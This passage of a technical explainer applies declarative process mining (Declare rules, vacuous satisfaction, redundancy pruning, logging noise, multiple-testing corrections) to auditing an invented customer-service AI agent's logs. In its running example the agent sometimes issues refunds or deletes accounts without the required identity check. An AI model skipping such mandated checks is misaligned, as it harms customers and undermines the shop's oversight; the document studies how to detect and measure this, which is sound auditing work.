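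The set of permitted activities is needed to tell whether an event is relevant to a prohibition. If a rule forbids eating and measuring in the same trace, the first measurement doesn't break the rule, which stays temporarily satisfied. But the measurement is relevant because it rules out eating from then on.

To automate this, the program labels each state of the rule's automaton with one of the four statuses by checking whether the state is accepting and whether accepting and non-accepting states can still be reached from it. It then lists the activities permitted in each state and marks every transition that changes the status or the permitted activities. Equivalent formulas produce the same minimal automaton, so the result doesn't depend on how the rule is written. The program replays each trace on the annotated automaton, which can be reused for every rule built from the same template.

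Di Ciccio and colleagues tried the method on an incident-management log from Volvo IT, using three templates like the order-and-delivery rule. They found 66, 139 and 1,272 rules that held in every trace only because no trace triggered them. The largest number came from the template with the most blanks, which produces more candidates and applies only after three activities occur in a particular order. Searching the log took about nine seconds, including less than half a second to build the automata.

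On a log of road traffic fines, the method and an existing tool, the Declare Miner, found the same 16 rules from standard templates. MINERful, which doesn't check for vacuous rules, returned those 16 and others. The method also found rules the existing tools could not, such as one requiring a penalty whenever the authority had sent a fine and then recorded its notification. About 53% of traces triggered that rule, and none broke it.

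Anyone reading rules mined from an agent's logs can use such a check to delete those with no evidence behind them. A miner can produce hundreds of unbroken rules just by combining activities that never occur in the required order, so a longer list of them doesn't show that the agent is more disciplined.

### Which event is the test?

The method has a drawback for precedence rules, which include many safety rules. Under the usual definition, which *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) also uses, a deletion activates the rule "no deletion before the identity check". In the annotated automaton, however, the rule forbids deletion only until the first identity check. After that, the rule is permanently satisfied, so no later event is relevant, not even a deletion.

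In the invented log of 1,000 customer-service runs, the same rule can therefore have three very different scores:

| What the program counts | Runs in the invented log |
|---|---|
| Runs that do not break the deletion rule | 1,000 |
| Runs with an event that is relevant to the automaton | 500 |
| Runs in which the agent deletes an account | 5 |

The figure of 500 is correct under the formal definition, but it would badly mislead an auditor, because in 495 of those runs the agent checked an identity and never deleted anything.

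The traffic-fines results show the same effect. One of the 16 rules is that nobody appeals to a judge before the authority has created a fine. Every trace in the log counted as a witness for this rule because every trace contains a fine, though presumably only some drivers appealed.

Di Ciccio and colleagues acknowledge that they count differently from earlier approaches. They define the strength of a rule in a trace as the number of relevant events. The meal rule has a strength of four in the eight-event trace above, whereas earlier methods would count its three meals. The difference is larger for precedence rules. If someone eats and measures four times in a row, the rule "no measurement before a meal" has a strength of one, because it can't be broken after the first meal. Earlier methods would count four measurements.

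The right count can depend on information that activity names leave out. If one person eats twice before measuring, a single measurement may be enough for both meals, but if two people eat, there should be two measurements. Di Ciccio and colleagues conclude that nobody can define a suitable count in general until rules also cover time, resources and data. Similarly, one identity check may be enough for an agent to issue two refunds to the same customer, but not if the second refund goes to somebody else.

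Cecconi and colleagues leave the choice to the user, but they say this does not solve the vacuity problem, because a user can still write a condition that is trivially true. Letting the user choose does suit auditors, who usually know that the deletion is the event they care about.

A report should give the number of activations, or times a rule was triggered, next to each rate. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes two common measures, the percentages of activations that fulfil and violate a rule. Both are 0 if the log contains no activations, so a violation rate of 0 can mean either that the agent always followed the rule or that it never faced the situation the rule covers.

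### Five successes out of five

The deletion rule's support is only 0.5%, so almost any threshold would discard it. Discarding the water rule this way is reasonable, but actions are often rare because they are drastic, and deleting the wrong person's account may be the worst thing this agent can do.

Keeping the rule on the list does not make the evidence for it strong. Suppose the agent skips the identity check before a share *p* of deletions, independently each time. The chance that five deletions contain no breach is (1 − *p*)⁵. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

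(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.549

*p* ≈ 0.451

An agent that skipped the check 45% of the time would still produce five clean deletions in one log out of 20. Five clean deletions are therefore enough to reject breach rates above 45% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. The true rate may be far below 45%.

By comparison, the agent broke the refund rule in eight of 400 runs, and the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of about 3.6% on the breach rate. The refund rule is therefore much better established than the rule with no known breaches.

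The limit falls slowly as clean deletions accumulate:

| Deletions, all after a check | Upper limit on the breach rate | Runs needed at five deletions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 4,000 |
| 59 | just under 5% | 11,800 |
| 299 | just under 1% | 59,800 |

These figures depend on the runs being independent. If all five customers filled in the same web form, and its wording prompted the agent to check, the five deletions are closer to one test than to five, and the real uncertainty is greater than calculated.

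Lowering the support threshold for every rule is a poor solution because it lets in too many other rules. In *A Knowledge-Based Integrated Approach for Discovering and Repairing Declare Maps*, Maggi, Bose and van der Aalst mined a log of 223 cases and 74 activities and found 453 rules with 100% support, 8,885 with at least 80% and 13,625 with at least 60%. An auditor would do better to list the high-stakes actions first, then look at every rule about them regardless of support. The shop could also stage deletion requests in a test environment instead of waiting for 11,800 ordinary runs. Fifty-nine clean results would bring the limit below 5%, though only for requests like the staged ones.

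### Rules that no run can keep

An agent may follow all the rules in a set less often than it follows any one of them. The rules may even conflict so that no run can satisfy them all, even if each rule holds in most runs.

Take a log with three traces, ⟨a⟩, ⟨b⟩ and ⟨a, b⟩:

| Rule | ⟨a⟩ | ⟨b⟩ | ⟨a, b⟩ | Share that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* occurs | yes | no | yes | 2 of 3 |
| *b* occurs | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 |
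| *a* and *b* do not both occur | yes | yes | no | 2 of 3 |

A miner with a 60% threshold would return all three rules, even though no run can satisfy all of them. Checking the rules in pairs would not reveal the conflict, because for each pair the log contains a trace that satisfies both rules.

These shares count every trace that keeps a rule, including traces that keep it only vacuously. *Resolving inconsistencies and redundancies in declarative process models* (Di Ciccio, Maggi and colleagues, 2017) defines support the same way, so the deletion rule in the invented log would have a support of 100% under that definition.

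*Ensuring Model Consistency in Declarative Process Discovery* (Di Ciccio, Maggi and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the work, says that the joint support of two rules can be anywhere between 0 and the smaller of their individual support scores, and that the exact figure has to be calculated from the log. When support is the share of traces in which a rule holds, the lower limit can be higher than 0. For example, if two rules each hold in 75% of traces, both must hold together in at least 50%.

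A set of rules is contradictory if no run can keep all of them. Every trace in the log must then break at least one of the rules, so the shares of traces that break each rule must add up to at least 100%. Rules that every trace keeps therefore cannot contradict one another. If each rule must hold in at least 75% of traces, at most 25% can break it, so a contradiction requires at least four rules.

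Di Ciccio and colleagues nevertheless found a contradiction among three rules at that threshold, in a Dutch bank's log of 13,087 applications for loans and overdrafts. The rules, mined with MINERful, were that preacceptance occurs in every case, that work on completing the application comes immediately after it, and that this work never comes immediately after it. If each rule had held in more than 75% of cases, over a quarter of cases would have kept all three, which is impossible. MINERful probably counted activations, the events that trigger a rule, rather than cases. The 2018 paper describes MINERful's support as a count of activations that do not lead to violations.

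Without the rule that preacceptance always occurs, the other two are compatible, because a case with no preacceptance satisfies both vacuously. The 2015 version wrongly described the two as contradictory on their own. In an agent's rules, such a pair would amount to a ban on an action the agent regularly takes.

A contradiction often means that the log mixes different kinds of run. In the invented log, half of the runs contain an identity check and half do not. At a threshold of 50%, a miner could output both "the agent checks identity" and "the agent does not check identity". If someone judged the agent by the whole list of rules, every run would fail because it would break one of these two. Splitting the log by type of request would be more useful than deleting one of the rules, since the agent checks identity before 98% of refunds and in at most 18% of the other runs.

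Compatible rules can also together imply a requirement that isn't on the list. *Making Sense of Declarative Process Models* (2015) notes that this can happen when one rule fixes how often an activity occurs and another is a response rule. Suppose the agent must close the ticket exactly once and a closure must follow every refund. Then the agent can't issue a refund after closing the ticket, because that refund would require a second closure.

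### Rules that add nothing

A rule is redundant if removing it leaves the same set of permitted runs. The simplest cause is subsumption, where every run that obeys one rule must also obey a weaker one. If *b* comes immediately after each *a*, then *b* also comes at some point after each *a*, and any run containing *a* also contains *b*. The order reverses for prohibitions. A ban on *a* and *b* in the same run is the strongest, followed by a ban on *b* at any time after *a*, then a ban on *b* immediately after *a*.

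Redundancy can also involve several rules about different activities. If *b* must follow *a* and *c* must follow *b*, then *c* must follow *a*. Similarly, two traces in the 2017 paper, ⟨a, b, a, b, a, b, c⟩ and ⟨a, b, a, b, a, c⟩, both begin with *a* and end with *c*. Those two facts imply that no *b* or *c* comes before the first *a*, and that a *c* follows every *a* and every *b*, but a miner would report these as four additional rules.

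In the loan log, the rule that staff finalize an application at most once is redundant. It follows from the facts that each case contains exactly one "partly submitted" step and that each finalization needs a new "partly submitted" step before it.

Comparing pairs of rules cannot find all such cases, so Di Ciccio and colleagues combine the rules' automata. The product of two automata runs both side by side and accepts a trace only if both accept it. Their program works through the list as follows:

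1. It starts with an automaton that accepts every possible trace.
2. It takes the next rule and checks whether the current automaton already accepts only traces that keep it. If so, the rule is redundant and the program drops it.
3. Otherwise, it forms the product with the rule's own automaton. If the product accepts at least one trace, the program keeps the rule and continues with the product.
4. If the product accepts nothing, the rule contradicts the ones already kept. The program tries the next weaker rule in the subsumption hierarchy, and drops the rule if no weaker version fits.

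Rules that hold in every trace are checked first, and only for redundancy. Testing every possible subset of a long list would be impractical, since one list of 108 rules would need about 3 × 10³² checks.

### The order of the rules changes the result

Because the program never removes a rule it has accepted, the outcome depends on which rules it considers first. Applied to the three-trace log above, the procedure gives these results:

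| Order considered | Rules that remain | Logged traces that keep them all |
|---|---|---|
| *a* occurs; *b* occurs; not both | *a* occurs; *b* occurs; *b* never comes after *a* | none |
| *a* occurs; not both; *b* occurs | *a* occurs; not both | ⟨a⟩ |
| *b* occurs; not both; *a* occurs | *b* occurs; not both | ⟨b⟩ |

In the first row, the program replaces "not both" with a weaker ban on *b* after *a*. The three remaining rules are consistent because the trace ⟨b, a⟩ would satisfy them all. But that trace is not in the log, and every trace in the log breaks one of the rules. Repairing a contradiction guarantees only that some run could obey all the rules, and the agent may never have produced such a run. An auditor should therefore replay the repaired list on the log and count the runs that obey every rule.

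The order in which the program checks rules also affects how much redundancy it finds. Suppose it has accepted "*g* follows *f*" and "*h* follows *f*", and then accepts "*h* follows *g*". This makes "*h* follows *f*" redundant, but the program does not recheck it. An optional second pass tests each remaining rule against all the others. On a log from Rabobank's IT department, this took about 10 to 20 times as long, though always less than 40 seconds.

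Di Ciccio and colleagues compared several orders in which to check the rules for redundancy. In one test on the loan log, a single pass over 226 mined rules found 172 redundant ones when it started with the types most likely to imply others, 149 when it started with activities that activate rules about many other activities, and 129 in random order. Starting with the types most likely to imply others gives the shortest list, while starting with the best-supported rules tends to keep those that fit the log best. Two auditors with the same log and thresholds can therefore end up with different lists if they check the rules in different orders, and a rule missing from one list may still be implied by the rules on it.

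### How much shorter the lists became

With looser thresholds, MINERful returned 306 rules for the loan log. Di Ciccio and colleagues' program removed 174 of them as redundant and two more because of contradictions, leaving 130. The Declare Miner returned 69 rules at the same thresholds. The program removed 28 as redundant and found no contradictions, leaving 41. Both mining tools had already pruned their lists with simpler methods.

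The researchers then applied both passes to rules that MINERful had mined from six logs:

| Log | Rules mined | Redundant rules |
|---|---|---|
| Loan applications at a Dutch bank | 226 | 204 (90%) |
| Incidents and problems at Volvo IT (three logs) | 126 | 53 (42%) |
| IT service management at Rabobank | 108 | 38 (35%) |
| Road traffic fines | 46 | 30 (65%) |

The number of rules on a mined list is therefore a poor measure of how much an analyst has learned about an agent. In the loan log, 22 rules permitted exactly the same runs as 226. Removing redundant rules still leaves rules that hold only by coincidence, unless the other rules imply them.

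A redundant rule can also be the one that matters most. Suppose another shop's agent begins every run with an identity check. That rule implies "no refund before an identity check" and "no deletion before an identity check", so the program may drop both. The shop later lets the agent answer simple questions without a check, which is harmless but breaks the general rule. An auditor using the shortened list would see that the rule was broken, but would have no separate rule for refunds or deletions. The shop's written policies should therefore stay on the list, even if other rules imply them.

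## Noise: errors added to clean logs

Every count so far depends on the log being accurate. In the invented log of 1,000 customer-service runs, eight of the 400 runs with a refund have no identity check before it. An agent that never skipped a check would produce much the same log if the logging software lost one identity check in 50.

Process miners call this noise, but they use the word for several different problems. Di Ciccio and Mecella (2013), in *Studies on the Discovery of Declarative Control Flows from Error-prone Data*, name three sources of misleading events: errors in carrying out the work, unlikely deviations from the usual process, and wrong recordings. Applied to the eight refunds, these give three explanations:

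- The agent skipped a check that the shop's policy required, which is a breach.
- The policy allows refunds without a check in rare cases, such as a product recall, so these are legitimate exceptions.
- The agent made the check but the log doesn't contain it, which is a recording error.

The shop should investigate a deviation if it is a breach, write it into the rule if it is an exception, and correct the log if it is a recording error. The activity names look the same in all three cases, so the shop needs other evidence to tell them apart. For instance, if the identity service keeps its own records, they would include any check that was done but is missing from the agent's log.

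To measure the effect of recording errors, researchers need to know what the log should have contained, so they start with a clean log and add the errors themselves.

### Adding errors on purpose

Di Ciccio (2013), in *On the Mining of Artful Processes*, used this approach to test the mining program MINERful. Each clean log had 1,000 random traces of up to 30 events, drawn from eight activities, *a* to *h*. Every trace in a log obeyed one chosen rule about *a*, or about *a* and *b*, and the other activities could occur anywhere. Di Ciccio repeated this for 18 rule templates.

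The errors affected only *a* and were extra *a*'s, missing *a*'s or a random mix of the two, at rates from 0% to 30%. Di Ciccio applied the rate either within every trace, to imitate a systematic mistake, or across the whole log, which left some traces untouched. Three types of error, two ways of spreading them, 31 rates and 50 repetitions make 9,300 logs per template and 167,400 in total. In each log, MINERful measured the event-based support of the rule that the clean traces had obeyed, which is the share of activations that satisfy the rule.

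The results depended on both the template and the type of error. Extra *a*'s did not affect the rule that a trace ends with *a*, for example, but missing *a*'s lowered its support. The definitions of the templates explain such differences:

| Rule | Extra *a* | Missing *a* |
|---|---|---|
| End: the trace ends with *a* | no effect | can break it |
| Responded existence: if *a* occurs, so does *b* | breaks it only if the trace has no *b* | no effect |
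| Response: a *b* follows every *a* | breaks it only after the last *b* | no effect |
| Alternate response: a *b* follows every *a* before the next *a* | can break it | no effect |
| Chain response: a *b* comes immediately after every *a* | breaks it in most positions | no effect |
| Precedence: *b* occurs only after an *a* | no effect | can break it |
| Alternate precedence: every *b* has its own earlier *a* | no effect | can break it |

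Di Ciccio's text swaps the results for alternate response and alternate precedence. An extra *a* can turn ⟨a, b⟩ into ⟨a, a, b⟩, which breaks alternate response. A missing *a* can turn ⟨a, b, a, b⟩ into ⟨a, b, b⟩, which breaks alternate precedence. Alternate succession requires both constraints, and its support fell with both types of error.

For the refund rule, *a* is the identity check and *b* is the refund. A check missing from the log therefore makes a compliant refund look like a breach, while a spurious check can only hide a real breach.

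Di Ciccio found prohibitions, such as the rule that *a* and *b* never occur in the same trace, "extremely 'resistant'" to errors of any kind. The way the errors were added probably explains much of the result for that rule. When Di Ciccio applied the error rate within each trace, the number of errors depended on how many *a*'s the trace already had. A clean trace with a *b* had no *a*'s, so it should have received no extra *a*'s that would break the rule.

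A rule that withstands errors in the log isn't necessarily true, either. In the thesis's test in which a colleague judged rules mined from project emails, prohibitions seemed to be the least reliable kind. Di Ciccio's explanation is that the less often an activity appears in a log, the more easily a claim about its absence holds.

### Why immediate succession is fragile

An error that breaks a weak rule in the hierarchy of templates also breaks every stricter rule that implies it, but an error can break a stricter rule without breaking the weaker one. Di Ciccio saw this in the rules that tie *a* and *b* together in both directions. Support fell least steeply for co-existence, which ignores order, then more steeply for succession, alternate succession and chain succession, which requires the two activities to be next to each other.

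To see how large the difference can be, suppose the true trace is ⟨b, a, b, c, b⟩ and the logging software loses each *b* independently with a probability of 10%.

| Rule | What has to go missing to break it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain response(a, b) | the *b* right after *a* | 10% |
| Response(a, b) | both *b*'s after *a* | 1% |
| Responded existence(a, b) | all three *b*'s | 0.1% |

A miner that keeps rules with at least 95% confidence would reject chain response and accept the other two, although all three hold in the true trace. So when a log has errors, the miner tends to report a weaker rule than the one the process follows.

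The weaker rules have an advantage only when *b* occurs more than once in a trace. If a trace contains only one *b*, losing it breaks all three rules, as would happen if the log dropped the only identity check an agent makes in a run.

Events unrelated to either activity can also violate a rule that requires immediate succession. One stray *d* between *a* and *b* violates chain response but not response or responded existence. Di Ciccio's experiment did not test this, because it changed only *a*. If a shop wants a refund to come immediately after an identity check, any background call the agent's software logs in between will look like a violation.

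### Errors and the choice of measure

Cecconi and colleagues ranked measures by how many of 16 built-in rules each one put near the top of its list. They then repeated the simulation after randomly deleting or duplicating 5% of the occurrences of every activity. Confidence ranked first both times, but the errors made its results much worse. Averaged over shortlists of different lengths, the number of built-in rules in its shortlist fell from 11 to 5.6, and their share of the shortlist fell from 25% to 6%.

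| Measure | Rank without errors | Rank with errors | Built-in rules' share of the shortlist, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 | 1 | 6.2% |
| Sebag-Schoenauer | 1 | 23 | 3.2% |
| Conviction | 10 | 5 | 11.2% |
| Odds ratio | 10 | 34 | 0.2% |
| Support | 15 | 17 | 3.9% |
| Lift | 16 | 6 | 11.4% |

The Sebag-Schoenauer measure divides the number of times a rule holds by the number of times it fails. The refund rule held 392 times and failed 8 times, so its score is 49. With no failures the score would be infinite, and with one it would be 399. Confidence would fall much less, from 100% with no failures to 99.75% with one and 98% with eight. Cecconi and colleagues attribute the collapse of Sebag-Schoenauer and the odds ratio to this kind of steep drop when the first counterexamples appear.

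Lift, which compares a rule's confidence with how often its target holds anyway, did much better on logs with added errors than on clean logs. Its shortlists contained a larger share of built-in rules than those of any other measure, and nearly twice the share in confidence's shortlists, but almost nine in ten of the rules on them were still not among the 16 built-in rules.

Errors also give rarely tested rules an advantage. If the logging software lost 5% of identity checks at random, the account deletion rule, tested five times, would still have a 77% chance (0.95^5) of a perfect score, assuming one check per run. The refund rule, tested 400 times, would almost certainly lose its perfect score. An auditor who ranked the two by confidence would then usually put the account deletion rule first.

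In another experiment, Cecconi and colleagues altered the activities of one rule at a time, at rates from 0% to 100%. They inserted activities to imitate duplicate records or events from elsewhere, and deleted them to imitate missing records or transactions that never completed. They also changed unrelated activities to look for indirect effects. They note that the measures would move the same way if the process had improved or the norms governing it had changed. A fall in confidence may therefore mean that the logging got worse, the agent got worse, or the shop changed its policy.

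### Thresholds below 100%

The simplest remedy is to accept rules that sometimes fail. Alman, Maggi and colleagues (2022) point out that a constraint may hold in only some of the logged traces, and that the log is only a sample of the cases that could occur. A miner that kept only rules that hold in 100% of traces would discard the refund rule because eight runs break it, whatever the cause.

With a confidence threshold of 95%, the miner accepts the refund rule at 98%, and would still accept it with 20 unverified refund runs instead of eight. The threshold is very easy to apply, and the exceptions remain in the log for inspection. But a list of accepted rules doesn't show the exceptions, so a reader may conclude that the agent always checks. The auditor should ask for the case number of every exception along with the rule.

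A fixed threshold also cuts rules off abruptly. The version of MINERful in the thesis softened this by keeping rules somewhat below the threshold, because several rules acting together can lower one another's support. With a threshold of 95%, it would keep rules down to 90%. It then rescaled each rule's support so that the threshold became 0 and perfect support stayed at 1. The refund rule, at 98%, would score 0.6, and a rule at 93% would score −0.4.

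Lowering the threshold can keep a real rule despite errors in the log, but raising it does little to remove wrong rules, because a rule that nothing in the log contradicts passes any threshold. In the email test, more than 85% of the rules that the colleague judged wrong had a support of 100%. The log was small, with 139 messages as evidence of 13 activities, so many of these rules were probably tested very few times.

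### Filtering rare runs first

An analyst can remove unusual behaviour before mining instead of tolerating exceptions. A common filter groups runs with identical sequences and deletes the groups with few members. If the rare sequences are mostly recording errors, the miner gets a cleaner log and can use a stricter threshold.

Suppose the shop deletes every sequence that occurs in fewer than ten runs. Only eight runs break the rule by issuing an unverified refund, so a sequence with such a refund can occur at most eight times. The filter deletes all eight runs, however similar they are. It also deletes all five runs with an account deletion, for the same reason.

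The refund rule holds in every remaining run. If all 392 compliant runs remain, the calculation used earlier for the account deletions gives an upper limit of just under 0.8% on the breach rate. The full log has an observed rate of 2% and an upper limit of about 3.6%. The shop would get a better score and a much lower estimate only because it had deleted the runs an auditor most needs to see.

| Treatment | Refund rule in the results | The eight runs |
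|---|---|---|
| Require 100% confidence | rejected | still in the log |
| Require 95% confidence | accepted at 98% | still in the log |
| Delete rare sequences, then mine | accepted at 100% | deleted |

Agents make the problem worse because they can handle the same request in many ways. If most sequences occur only once, filtering out rare sequences deletes most of the log. Filtering out rare activities keeps more runs, but if delete_account is rare, it removes every such event, and no rule about deletions can then be found.

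Filtering can still be useful if the analyst keeps the full log. The analyst can mine rules from the filtered version, then use a conformance checker to test them on every original run. The eight refunds would reappear as violations of a rule mined without them. Rules about deletions would still be missing, so the shop would have to supply those itself.

### Rules with a stated frequency

A probabilistic constraint pairs a temporal rule with the share of runs that should follow it. The shop's constraint might require an identity check before the refund in at least 95% of refund runs. The program checks each run against the temporal rule, then compares the share that follow it with the required share. Probabilistic constraints can suit real policies, such as requiring a supervisor to review at least one refund in ten.

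The shop has to specify which runs count. If 98% of all runs had to follow the refund rule, the 600 runs without a refund would count as successes. Up to 20 runs could then break the rule, which is 5% of the runs with a refund.

An agent can also fail a compliance check by chance. Suppose the agent skips the check in 2% of refund runs, independently each time, and the shop requires 98% compliance. In a log of 400 refund runs, the agent fails if more than eight runs break the rule. This would happen in about four logs out of ten, even if the agent's behaviour had not changed. The shop can allow a margin for this, but then small declines in compliance will also pass.

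Probabilistic rules are harder to interpret in combination, because the share of runs that follow each rule does not determine how many runs break two at once. A run can follow or break each rule, which gives four combinations for two rules and more than a million for 20, so reasoning about a long list can require a lot of computation.

The most serious drawback for an auditor is that a single run can't violate a probabilistic constraint. With a required share of 95%, the invented log complies, so the program would not flag any of the eight refunds. If the shop's policy actually requires a check for every refund, the percentage measures how often the agent follows the policy and should not replace it. Reviewers can still examine the individual runs and label the breaches.

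### The errors in agent logs

The experiments inserted and deleted events at random. Agent logs probably contain some errors like these, but retries, timeouts, interrupted runs and parallel calls also produce errors with more structure. Their effects follow from the definitions of the templates:

| Error | What the log contains | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | two refund calls for one payment | falsely breaks the rule that each refund needs a fresh check, but not simple precedence |
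| Timeout | a call to the identity service that never returned a result | may count as a check and hide a breach |
| Truncated run | the start of a run without its end | falsely breaks response and existence rules, but not precedence |
| Parallel calls in the wrong order | a refund recorded before a check that finished earlier | falsely breaks precedence, but not co-existence |

Retries are the closest match to the added noise, since Cecconi and colleagues also duplicated events. But they spread their duplicates at random, while retries cluster around slow or failing tools. An outage can affect dozens of consecutive runs and leave the rest of the log clean. So if all eight refunds fall within the same hour, a logging failure or a faulty tool is more likely than eight separate decisions to skip the check.

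Truncation differs more from random deletion because it removes everything after some point. If a refund remains in the log, so does any check recorded before it. Truncation therefore can't create a false breach of the refund rule, though it can hide a real one by cutting off the refund. It can easily create a false breach of the closing rule, because the 20 runs without a ticket closure might be runs whose recording stopped early. The shop could look for a marker that each run had ended before counting these runs as failures.

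Sorting the events correctly isn't enough to fix the errors that parallel calls cause. If the agent requests the identity check and the refund at the same time, it hasn't waited for the check's result. But the log may record the check first because it finished sooner, so the run appears to comply. To show whether the check could have influenced the refund, the log must record when the refund call started and when the check's result arrived.

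For uncertain events, Di Ciccio suggested a different remedy as future work. Each event would carry a score for how likely the activity was to have taken place, and the miner would weight its counts by that score. The idea came from emails, where a program had to guess whether a message was evidence of an activity. In an agent log, an identity check that timed out could count for less than one that returned a result. Someone would have to choose the weights, though, and the shop can often find out whether a refund went through by looking up the payment.

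Adding random errors is therefore a poor way to test how far the rules in a particular agent log can be trusted. A shop could run a better test with the errors its own systems make. MINERful can still generate artificial logs from a set of rules and check how well a log conforms to them (Iacometta and Di Ciccio, 2025, *Declarative Process Mining with MINERful, Reloaded*). The shop could generate runs that obey its policies, then cut some short, repeat calls in bursts and swap neighbouring events at the rates it finds in its own logs. If its systems fail to record one check in 50, an agent that always checks will appear to make about eight unverified refunds in 400.

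## Comparing rules between two logs

Suppose the shop in the invented example moves its agent to a new model. The next 1,000 runs again include 400 with one refund each, but the agent skips the identity check before 20 of those refunds, compared with eight under the old model, so the breach rate rises from 2% to 5%. The new model may be more likely to skip the check, but the number of breaches would usually differ between two batches of runs even if the agent hadn't changed.

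Process miners have the same problem when they compare variants of a process, such as the treatment of older and younger patients in one hospital. Much early work paid little attention to whether the differences could be due to chance. *Detection of statistically significant differences between process variants through declarative rules* (Cecconi, Augusto and Di Ciccio, 2021) compares Declare rules between two logs and tests each difference for statistical significance.

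### Shuffling runs between the logs

Their program works through these steps:

1. A miner finds rules in each log separately. Cecconi and colleagues used MINERful with loose thresholds, so that less regular behaviour would also enter the comparison.
2. The program merges the two lists and measures the confidence of every rule in both logs. In the sepsis log, for example, a lactic acid test follows 83% of triages among older patients and 53% among younger ones, a difference of 0.30.
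3. It drops redundant rules and rules whose confidence differs by less than 0.01.
4. It pools the traces of both logs, deals them at random into two new logs of the original sizes and measures each rule's difference again. It does this 1,000 times.
5. It counts the shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. If five of the 1,000 do, the rule's p-value is 0.005. The program keeps rules with a p-value of 0.01 or less.
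6. It ranks these rules by the size of the difference and describes the top ones in plain sentences.

The shuffled logs provide a null distribution, the range of differences that chance would produce if it didn't matter which log a run came from. In the invented example, the 800 pooled refunds include 28 breaches, so a shuffle puts 14 in each log on average. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, happens in about 3% of shuffles, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives a slightly lower p-value, about 0.02.

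When two rules overlap, the program keeps the weaker one, whereas a program that shortens a single list of rules usually keeps the stricter one. In the sepsis log, for example, the strict rule that triage and antibiotics alternate in that order has a confidence of 0.82 for older patients and 0.49 for younger ones. The much weaker rule that patients with a sepsis triage also receive antibiotics has the same two scores. The groups therefore differ in how often patients receive antibiotics, and reporting the strict rule would wrongly draw attention to the order of triage and antibiotics.

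Users can also set a minimum confidence. Cecconi and colleagues write that the program drops a rule if its confidence is below the minimum in both logs, but their pseudocode drops it if its confidence is below the minimum in either log. This discrepancy doesn't affect their results because the default minimum is 0. But a shop that followed the pseudocode and raised the minimum could lose the rules it most needs to see, which are those that one model follows and the other doesn't.

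### Four real comparisons

Cecconi and colleagues tried the method on four public logs, each of which they divided into two groups:

| Log | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Volvo IT | Company A2: 553 traces | Company C: 4,417 traces |
| Building permits | Municipality 1: 1,199 traces | Municipality 2: 831 traces |
| Road traffic fines | Fines of 50 euros or more: 21,243 traces | Lower fines: 129,127 traces |
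| Sepsis | Patients aged 70 or over: 678 traces | Patients aged 35 or under: 76 traces |

In the sepsis log, the older patients were more likely to enter normal care (by 37.4 percentage points), to receive intravenous antibiotics (33.9) and to receive intravenous liquid (31.2). The program reports such differences in the form "37.4% more likely", which understates them. For instance, a rise from 53% to 83% is 30 points but makes the event 57% more likely.

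The printed list has 12 differences, and the other nine repeat these three. Nearly every patient goes through registration and triage, so "if registration occurs, admission to normal care also occurs" means almost the same as "admission to normal care occurs". Cecconi and colleagues leave removing such repetition to future work.

For the municipalities, all of the top ten differences are rules that appear in only one of the two logs. Five of them concern the same activity code, which the other municipality may not have used. The same could easily happen in a comparison of agent logs. If the new version had one extra tool, rules about that tool would fill the top of the list, far above the change in refunds.

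Cecconi and colleagues compared the new method's output and running time with those of two earlier tools. On the permits log, the new method took 327 seconds, while one earlier tool took 4,901 seconds and the other hit a three-hour limit. They did not plant known differences in a log to see how many the method would find, so the evaluation doesn't measure the method's error rate.

### How a large search produces false differences

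Cecconi and colleagues apply the 1% significance level to each rule separately and leave correction for multiple testing to future work. The sepsis log has 16 activities, so their 13 templates can produce about 2,600 rules. If age had no effect on treatment and the program tested all of these rules, about 26 would still pass by chance. Mining and pruning leave fewer rules to test, but still more than a handful.

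The three main sepsis findings would still be significant after correcting for all 2,600 rules, since even the smallest difference, 31 points, is more than five standard errors from zero. Smaller differences further down such a list are much less certain.

*A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) reports that if 100,000 spurious patterns are each tested at the 5% level, about 5,000 will pass. Suppose the shop's agent has 20 activities. These form 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, so ten templates with two blanks produce 3,800 candidate rules. If the new model behaves exactly like the old one, testing each rule at the 5% level will flag about 190 of them. The actual number could be well above or below this because the rules overlap. For example, if the second batch happens to contain more identity checks, many rules that mention the check will shift together.

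The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false finding below 5%. For 3,800 rules, the corrected level is 0.05 / 3,800, or about 0.000013. The refund rule's p-value of 0.02 would be significant if the shop had named that one rule in advance, but it is about 1,600 times the corrected level. To meet that level, the new model would have had to skip 37 checks instead of 20.

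A less strict method, Benjamini-Hochberg, limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. The refund rule would pass only if at least 1,520 of the 3,800 rules had p-values of 0.02 or less.

A plain shuffle test with 1,000 shuffles also can't give a p-value below 0.001, because the program's count starts at one. No rule could then pass the corrected level, however large its difference between the logs. The shop would need at least 76,000 shuffles for any rule to pass.

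A better way to use the shuffles is to record the largest difference among all the rules in each shuffle, then compare the real differences with this list of maximums. A rule whose difference exceeds 95% of the maximums is significant even after correcting for the number of rules compared. Because the shuffles move whole runs, overlapping rules keep their overlap and the correction is no stricter than it needs to be. The program should first scale each difference by its expected variation, because the differences for rarely activated rules vary the most by chance. The 2009 paper *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* similarly uses randomised data so that standard corrections can be applied to the output of any mining algorithm.

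Pruning doesn't remove the problem. Hämäläinen and Webb warn that some filters distort the test that follows. The shop should correct for every rule it searched, because discarding the rules with small differences and then correcting only for those left uses the same evidence twice.

### Naming the rules first

The number of rules tested determines how much data the shop needs. If the breach rates stay at exactly 2% and 5%, the refund rule becomes significant at these sizes:

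| Rules tested | Level for each rule | Refunds needed under each model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | about 290 |
| 10 | 0.005 | about 590 |
| 3,800 | 0.000013 | about 1,430 |

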